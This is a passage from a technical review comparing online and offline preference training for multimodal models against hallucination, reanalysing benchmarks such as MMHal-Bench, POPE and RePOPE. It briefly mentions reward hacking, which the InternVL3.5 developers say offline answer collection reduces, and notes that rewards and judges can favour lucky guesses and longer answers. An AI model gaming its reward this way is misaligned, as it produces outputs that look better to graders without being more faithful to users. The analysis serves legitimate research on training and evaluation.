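SLiC: max(0, 1 − βm).

Once βm reaches 3, DPO still pushes the two answers slightly further apart, SLiC no longer does, and IPO pulls them back towards a margin of 1. On POVID, IPO scored 3.11 on MMHal-Bench and 82.3 on LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, and SLiC scored 3.15 and 82.0. Both did about as well as mixed DPO without a 34-billion-parameter judge during training. The drop in helpfulness that online training seemed to repair may therefore have come from DPO's loss function or from noise, rather than from offline training itself.

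### Head-to-head tests in 2025 and 2026

In a later experiment, *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the online method a better scorer. During training, the policy writes 16 answers to each question, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. The scorer therefore compares text with text, much as Fact-RLHF's reward model can do with captions. The method trains only on pairs with a large difference in score, and if all 16 answers are poor, it uses the reference as the preferred answer.

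A set of 16 answers is far more likely than a pair to include a useful contrast, where some answers mention an invented object and others don't. If the policy invents an object in 90% of its answers, 18% of pairs will include this contrast, compared with 81% of sets of 16.

OViP also trains on generated images. A language model describes how the worse answer differs from the better one, and an image generator draws a picture that matches the worse answer. The policy then learns to give the better answer a higher probability with the real image than with the generated one.

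The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same 8,730 examples with each method. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version. "Iterative DPO" made two passes through the data, replacing the stored pairs with new ones from the policy before the second pass. GRPO was fully online and also made two passes.

| Training | Absent objects, share of all mentioned (AMBER) | Labelled objects mentioned (AMBER) | Answers with an absent object (Object HalBench) | MMHal-Bench | Change in general accuracy |
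|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 1.90 | – |
| Offline DPO | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.6% | 2.35 | −3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.9% | 48.7% | 27.1% | 2.32 | −3.0 |
| GRPO, two passes | 4.8% | 51.2% | 35.0% | 2.45 | −3.8 |
| OViP, one pass | 4.0% | 51.1% | 33.2% | 2.52 | +0.9 |
| OViP, two passes | 4.0% | 51.6% | 29.5% | 2.65 | −1.0 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that online training works better than offline training. On their combined index, which rises when a model mentions fewer false objects and more true ones, offline DPO improved the model by 1.65, GRPO by 6.75 and one pass of OViP by 9.58. They justify the index by treating an omitted object as a kind of hallucination. If only false statements count, offline DPO does better than GRPO on both measures of absent objects. GRPO's advantage is that its policy kept describing as much as before, but it didn't protect general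 accuracy any better than DPO did.

The case for online training is clearer for the 13-billion-parameter model. Offline DPO and two passes of OViP both cut the share of absent objects to 3.6%, but the OViP policy mentioned 53.7% of the labelled objects, compared with 50.6% for the DPO policy.

OViP differs from DPO in its use of generated images as well as its timing, so the fairest comparison is a test in which the researchers kept the DPO loss and changed only when the policy wrote its answers. After one pass, online DPO scored at least four points higher on the combined index than DPO with answers collected beforehand. In a second pass, every method that was not fully online got worse on the index, while the online ones kept improving. The researchers attribute this to stored answers no longer resembling what the policy writes.

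This fits the Apple result. When all the answers come from the policy, new ones are more useful for training than old ones. Pairs designed to contain hallucinations, like POVID's, can still be more useful than either for reducing hallucination.

#### GRPO against an improved form of DPO

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, reached the opposite verdict on GRPO. Their method, VIGIL, adds a term to offline DPO that encourages the policy to rely on the image. For an answer y it measures

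gain = log[ π(y | image, question) / π(y | masked image, question) ],

where the masked version prevents the text part of the model from attending to the image. If the policy gives "the apple is red" a probability of 0.6 with the image and 0.5 without it, the gain is only 0.18, so the answer owes little to the picture. Training increases the gain for preferred answers, with less force on those that already depend strongly on the image.

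| Training of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL | POPE, hardest version | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for POPE accuracy | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

GRPO did worse than VIGIL on POPE even though POPE accuracy was its reward. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the reward reinforcing lucky guesses along with answers based on the image. They add that GRPO would have to generate and score extra masked answers to make the comparison that VIGIL makes within a single loss. But they compared GRPO with VIGIL, their own improved method, and not with plain DPO, so the result doesn't show that offline training is generally better. A yes/no reward is also a poor guide to writing faithful descriptions, and a reward that checked claims in long answers might have helped GRPO more on MMHal-Bench.

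#### Improvements within offline training

Changing the offline loss can have a larger effect than switching to online training. In *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had a hallucination score on AMBER of 39.9 with ordinary DPO and 16.1 with the paper's modified loss (lower is better). Ordinary DPO is therefore a fairly weak baseline for judging online methods.

Other researchers keep the offline loss but build the preference pairs from the policy's own outputs. In *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model generates its own pairs, and it did better than strong baselines that used human feedback, with a similar amount of data and cost. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) updates the model between rounds of data collection. Several models write answers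 to each question, one revises them, and a verifier checks them against a reference answer. Questions that yield no acceptable answer go to the next round, where models trained with DPO on the first round's pairs try again. In the third round, the revising model can also read the reference answer.

This produced 89,000 pairs, which improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on tests of hallucination, general questions and reading text. Wang, Liao and colleagues designed their verifier to check whether an answer fulfils the request, because they think pairs built around hallucination do little beyond reducing hallucination. POVID's effect on MMVet in the Apple study is consistent with this view.

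#### What theory adds

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a simple case in which RLHF and offline DPO reach equally good policies and online DPO reaches a better one. This proves that online DPO can have an advantage, but not that it has one in real models. For text models, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has lower training noise, but that lowering its loss is not guaranteed to raise the reward.

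### What developers of recent models use

Some developers now use both kinds of training in sequence. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3.5*, trained a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory with an offline stage followed by an online one. The offline stage, called MPO, adds the DPO loss to a loss that judges each answer individually and to ordinary imitation. The online stage uses GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits how far the probability of a whole answer can move in one update. It measures the movement as

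s = [π(y) / π_old(y)]^(1/n),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. If a 100-token answer becomes e¹⁰ times as likely, s is e^0.1, or about 1.11, so one unusual token has little influence.

They measured the cost of each stage for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training after fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average on seven reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| Offline stage only | 300 | 56.3 |
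| Online stage only, one pass | 5,500 | 57.3 |
| Online stage only, two passes | 11,000 | 58.2 |
| Offline, then online | 5,800 | 60.3 |

The offline stage gained 2.7 points with about a twentieth of the computation that one online pass needed to gain 3.7. The two stages together gained 6.7, slightly more than the sum, and did better than two online passes with roughly half the computation. Wang, Gao and colleagues explain that the offline stage gives the online stage a stronger starting model, which trains more stably. They also say that collecting answers before training reduces reward hacking and lets several models share the same answers. These results are good evidence of an efficiency gain for reasoning, but none of the seven benchmarks measures hallucination, so the study does not test whether the gain carries over to faithful description.

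The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in a different sequence. The first stage has 600 steps on questions with checkable answers, with 512 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or about 4.9 million answers. A language model compares each answer with the known one and marks down correct results that rest on faulty reasoning. The second stage has 300 steps on open-ended requests, with about 1.2 million answers, roughly five times as many as in LLaVA-RLHF's reinforcement learning. The image encoder stays frozen throughout.

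The developers call the second stage RLHF, but it differs considerably from Sun and colleagues' method. A reward model compares the policy's answer with one from a stronger model, writes out its reasoning and gives a score. The description of the stage mentions no people comparing the policy's answers. Fixed penalties supplement the learned score. An answer with a fabricated reference or link gets no reward, and one that expresses unjustified certainty loses points, which should make the policy more likely to acknowledge uncertainty, for example when a sign is too blurred to read.

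ByteDance uses human preferences more directly, training its reward model for Seed1.5-VL on people's rankings. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, ByteDance alternates between fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning, and the best answers from each reinforcement learning round become examples for the next round of fine-tuning. The reward model also helps choose fine-tuning examples. ByteDance sampled questions across different tasks from an open collection of 1.5 million and had its model write several answers to each. A language model discarded the incorrect answers, and the reward model picked those that people would probably like best, leaving about 30,000 examples.

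Sun and colleagues gained almost nothing by filtering LLaVA's data with their reward model. In ByteDance's version, the policy writes the candidate answers and another model first checks their correctness, so the reward model has to judge only which of several correct answers people would prefer. During reinforcement learning, ByteDance rewards only the final answer and deliberately leaves the reasoning before it unsupervised. The model therefore isn't penalized for inventing an object in its reasoning unless the mistake affects the final answer.

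## Whether the trained models hallucinated less

LLaVA-RLHF's reinforcement learning started from LLaVA-SFT+, the model fine-tuned on the improved data, so the difference between the two models shows what the human comparisons and the reward model added. Sun and colleagues report results for both models at two sizes.

| Measure | 7B, fine-tuned | 7B, LLaVA-RLHF | 13B, fine-tuned | 13B, LLaVA-RLHF |
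|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, average rating (0 to 6) | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |
| POPE, F1 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| POPE, share of yes answers | 47.1% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |

Reinforcement learning made the models more helpful on LLaVA-Bench, but they hallucinated about as often as before on MMHal-Bench. The smaller model gave one more hallucinated answer out of 96, and the larger one gave two more. With 96 answers, each rate is uncertain by nine or ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark could have missed a modest improvement.

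### Why the rating rose anyway

On MMHal-Bench's scale, an answer gets 3 points for having no hallucination and up to 3 more for being informative. If h is the share of answers with a hallucination, then

average rating = 3 · (1 − h) + average informativeness.

The published rates correspond to 64 and 65 hallucinated answers for the smaller models and 53 and 55 for the larger ones, so the formula gives the two parts separately.

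| Model | Points for truth | Points for informativeness | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 7B, LLaVA-RLHF | 0.97 | 1.08 | 2.05 |
| 13B, fine-tuned | 1.34 | 1.09 | 2.43 |
| 13B, LLaVA-RLHF | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2.53 |

The whole increase came from informativeness, and the points for truth fell slightly.

The scale also favours empty answers. A model that gave a true but useless answer to every question would average 3.0, above LLaVA-RLHF's best score of 2.53. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommended using MMHal-Bench together with LLaVA-Bench in the first version of their paper.

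The hallucination rate could put LLaVA-RLHF at a disadvantage, because an answer with one false statement counts the same as an answer with five, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each sentence is false with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n sentences contains a hallucination with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of 68% then implies p = 32% for three-sentence answers but only 17% for six-sentence ones. If reinforcement learning doubled the length of the answers, an unchanged rate would mean that individual sentences had become much more reliable. Sun and colleagues do not report lengths or errors per sentence, so their results can't rule this out.

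The ratings for each type of question are inconclusive. The smaller model improved on comparisons between objects and got worse on questions about absent objects, while the larger one lost 0.25 on comparisons and gained 0.92 on absent objects. Because the two models changed in opposite directions, much of the change is probably due to chance. Ratings for full descriptions of an image rose for both models, by 0.58 and 0.75, which fits the gain in informativeness.

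### Fewer invented objects, more missed ones

POPE gives a different picture once its two kinds of error are separated. Yes is the correct answer to half of the questions, so accuracy a and the share of yes answers s determine both error rates:

absent objects confirmed = s − a + 0.5,
present objects denied = 1.5 − a − s.

The table applies these formulas to the averages over POPE's three versions.

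| Model | Absent objects confirmed | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| 7B, LLaVA-RLHF | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| 13B, fine-tuned | 7.8% | 24.0% |
| 13B, LLaVA-RLHF | 5.2% | 27.2% |

When asked about objects that weren't in the picture, LLaVA-RLHF wrongly said yes about a third less often than the model it was trained from, at both sizes. This is the best evidence in the paper that training reduced hallucination, and the F1 score doesn't reflect it. However, the models also said more often that objects in the picture were absent, which is just as false as inventing an object. The total number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the models had become less likely to say yes but no better at telling which objects were present.

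That reluctance may have little to do with the image. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rephrased POPE's questions in the negative, so that each correct answer flipped, and compared the results for 20 versions of nine models. A model's accuracy on the original questions was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on the rephrased ones (0.36). Qwen-VL-7B, which had a habit of answering no, fell from 79.1% to 50.0% accuracy, and its share of yes answers dropped from 32.5% to 2.1%. Running the same test on LLaVA-RLHF and its starting model would show whether reinforcement learning had taught a similar habit.

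#### Errors in the answer key

Some of LLaVA-RLHF's extra denials may have been correct. Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models levelled off between 86 and 88 on POPE even when they improved elsewhere. They reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found the official answer incorrect or disputable in 20. Some disputes were about language, since people in some countries distinguish a car from a truck more sharply than in others.

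Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-examined all 500 images. Two people agreed on a new label for each question.

| POPE's official answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | 1.7% | 4.3% |

*RePOPE* corrects the labelling errors, typical examples of which were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. It also drops ambiguous questions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear".

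Most of the labelling errors in POPE are in its yes labels, so the benchmark lowers the scores of models that rarely say yes. These models moved up the F1 ranking when Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models with the new labels.

| Model | Share of yes answers on POPE | Rank on POPE | Rank on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 | 10 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 4 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 | 2 |
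| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.9% | 13 | 5 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 | 4 |

The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF answered yes 41.8% of the time, about as often as the models that climbed. Neuhaus and Hein did not test it, but its 1.2-point drop in F1 could easily come from label errors. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) introduced an earlier corrected version of the benchmark, which also leaves out questions that people can't settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table.

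### What the human judges preferred

LLaVA-Bench scores, which are relative to answers by a text-only GPT-4, rose most for complex reasoning. They went from 95.0 to 109.5 for the smaller model and from 93.9 to 110.1 for the larger, so the judge rated LLaVA-RLHF's answers above GPT-4's own. Scores for conversation and detailed description rose by only four to eight points. The training reward also slightly favoured longer answers on reasoning questions, and judges often prefer longer answers.

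Sun and colleagues also had three people compare answers from the fine-tuned model and LLaVA-RLHF without knowing which model had written which.

| Result | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF better | 35 | 49 |
| Fine-tuned model better | 20 | 11 |
| Tie | 41 | 36 |

The reported p-values are 0.022 for the smaller model and 7.56 × 10⁻⁷ for the larger one. An exact two-sided sign test, which ignores ties, reproduces the larger model's p-value but gives 0.058 for the smaller model, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The preference is therefore clear for the larger model and only suggestive for the smaller one.

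The paper does not give the question the evaluators answered. It presents the study as a check that LLaVA-RLHF's responses are more helpful, so the evaluators may not have been voting on hallucination. Their votes fit that reading, because the preference was much stronger for the larger model, whose MMHal-Bench rating rose by only 0.10 but whose LLaVA-Bench score rose more than the smaller model's. An evaluator who noticed an invented detail could still have preferred the fuller answer.

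### Where the "60% improvement" comes from

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues claim a 60% improvement on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines", without saying how they calculated it. The figure most likely comes from their ablation, in which the original 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scores 1.3 and the finished model 2.1, a rise of 62%. Better fine-tuning data raised the score from 1.3 to 1.8 before any reinforcement learning, and Fact-RLHF added the remaining 0.3.

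The starting figure is also uncertain, because the paper's detailed results give the original model 1.55 instead of 1.3. The model's scores on the other benchmarks are identical in both places, so the two figures probably come from separate runs of the same model. The size of the improvement depends heavily on which baseline is used.

| Starting point | Rating before | LLaVA-RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
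| Original 7B LLaVA, ablation | 1.3 | 2.1 | 62% |
| Original 7B LLaVA, detailed results | 1.55 | 2.05 | 32% |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 1.76 | 2.05 | 16% |
| Fine-tuned 13B model | 2.43 | 2.53 | 4% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 2.14 | 2.53 | 18% |
| Original 13B LLaVA | 1.11 | 2.53 | 128% |

InstructBLIP was the strongest of the outside models in the comparison. The last row exaggerates the improvement because Sun and colleagues chose the benchmark's questions to make the model in that row hallucinate, so almost any other model would look better on them.

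Percentages are a poor way to express these gains because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the ratings ran from 1 to 7, the same answers would score 2.3 and 3.1, and the gain would be 35% instead of 62%.

The paper's introduction has a similar problem with POPE. It lists LLaVA-RLHF's F1 as 82.7, which is the score of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-RLHF scored 81.5 and 81.9.

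### A judge that cannot see the picture

MMHal-Bench's judge, GPT-4, is given only text, so it has to guess whether a detail is true when neither the list of objects nor the reference answer mentions it. In one worked example from its prompt, a model describes a brown dog lying on a beach near the water, and the reference mentions a dog on a beach but neither its colour nor any water. The example treats "near the water" as a hallucination and "brown" as acceptable. The person who wrote the example could check both details against the photograph, which GPT-4 can't do for new answers.

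The prompt warns the judge that the reference may be incomplete and tells it to be cautious. That should stop the judge from marking some true details as hallucinations, but the judge will also miss some invented ones as a result.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The answers came from the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and from IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter open model, neither of which had been trained with reinforcement learning on human comparisons. Even at 94% agreement, GPT-4 would misjudge about six of the benchmark's 96 answers, which is more than the differences of one and two answers to be detected here.

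Yan and colleagues checked the benchmark independently, using GPT-4o as the text-only judge. They ran it twice on the same 20 model versions with different random seeds, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.88, the lowest among the benchmarks they tested. The benchmark's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.75, compared with 0.96 for POPE. They judged that only 79% of a sample of its questions had a correct reference answer and tested the intended kind of hallucination.

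The first correlation gives a rough idea of how much of LLaVA-RLHF's gain could be noise. In classical test theory, the random error in a score has a standard deviation of

SD · √(1 − r),

where SD is the spread of scores across models and r is the correlation between repeated tests. The eleven models in Sun and colleagues' results have an SD of 0.40, so with r = 0.88 the error is about 0.14 for one score and 0.19 for the difference between two. The larger model's gain of 0.10 is well within this. The smaller model's gain of 0.29 is one and a half times the error, which is weak evidence even for better informativeness.

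#### Two ways to repair the judge

Amirloo and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on two models with their own and disagreed in 21 of 96 cases. The judge marked some correct answers as hallucinated, missed some hallucinations and often underrated helpfulness. They then had GPT-4o judge the answers with the same prompt and scale, but also gave it the image. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, this changed which training methods appeared to work.

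| Training | Text-only judge | Judge with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| Online DPO on POVID's questions | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Mixed online and offline DPO on POVID | 2.83 | 3.10 |
| Offline DPO on POVID | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| Offline DPO on human corrections from RLHF-V | 3.15 | 3.26 |

Online and mixed DPO made the model worse according to the text-only judge, but improved it according to the judge that was also given the image. The new judge also scored the human corrections clearly higher than POVID's inserted errors, which the old one had scored equally. Some of these differences may come from replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o rather than from adding the image.

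*RLAIF-V* (2024) takes the opposite approach, keeping a text-only GPT-4 as the judge and giving it far more text, with descriptions averaging 706 words that people had corrected and extended. It withholds the image because GPT-4V often got the presence and number of objects wrong. In the resulting benchmark, RefoMB, GPT-4 compares two models' answers. People agreed with 96 of 100 of its verdicts, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. However, long descriptions are expensive, and RefoMB covers only 120 images.

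Neither fix has become standard. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) still uses the original prompt and a text-only judge, now GPT-4.1 mini. If the judge's output contains no valid rating, the answer gets 0 and so counts as a hallucination.

### Later measurements

*RLAIF-V* also independently evaluates the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF on MMHal-Bench. The model scored 2.02 and hallucinated in 62.5% of its answers, compared with 2.53 and 57% in the original paper. The 0.51-point gap is five times the gain that Sun and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning at that size. Different versions of GPT-4 or different settings for generating answers could explain the gap.

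The researchers also had people count hallucinated answers to RLHF-V's 146 questions, so this count doesn't depend on an automatic judge. The last column below gives the percentage of comparisons in which RefoMB's judge found the model more trustworthy than GPT-4V, so 50% means the two were rated equally trustworthy.

| Model | Answers with a hallucination, counted by people | Image descriptions with an absent object | Trustworthiness against GPT-4V |
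|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 72.6% | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 67.1% | 54.5% | 36.9% |
| RLHF-V 13B | 55.5% | 12.2% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B after RLAIF-V training | 44.5% | 10.5% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4V | 45.9% | 13.6% | 50.0% |

LLaVA-RLHF had the highest human-counted hallucination rate in *RLAIF-V*'s main comparison. It invented fewer objects in descriptions than LLaVA-1.5 but was worse on the other two measures. Its trustworthiness was especially low on questions about relations (7.1%) and on reasoning about attributes (12.5%), although there were only about a dozen questions of each kind. LLaVA-RLHF's largest gains on LLaVA-Bench had been in reasoning, so the answers that one judge scored highly may have contained many of the errors that another judge found. The comparison leaves out the fine-tuned model that LLaVA-RLHF started from, so it can't show whether reinforcement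 learning helped or hurt.

The comparison shows that preference training can reduce hallucination substantially. RLAIF-V training lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 67.1% to 44.5% by human count. A 34-billion-parameter open model supplied the preferences by splitting each answer into claims and counting the false ones. The researchers also discarded pairs with very short preferred answers until preferred and rejected answers had nearly equal average lengths, which kept the policy from learning to favor answers by length.

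Human labels also reduced hallucination by a large amount, but less than machine preferences did. When the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 directly on RLHF-V's human corrections, the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 54.5% to 28.5%. With machine preferences on the same questions, it fell to 10.1%. The researchers think the gap arose partly because people had corrected answers from Muffin, the original LLaVA and three other models, but none from LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose mistakes follow a different pattern.

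MM-RLHF has 120,000 human comparison pairs, while LLaVA-RLHF has 10,000. The headline gains Zhang and colleagues reported for MM-RLHF in February 2025 were 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety.
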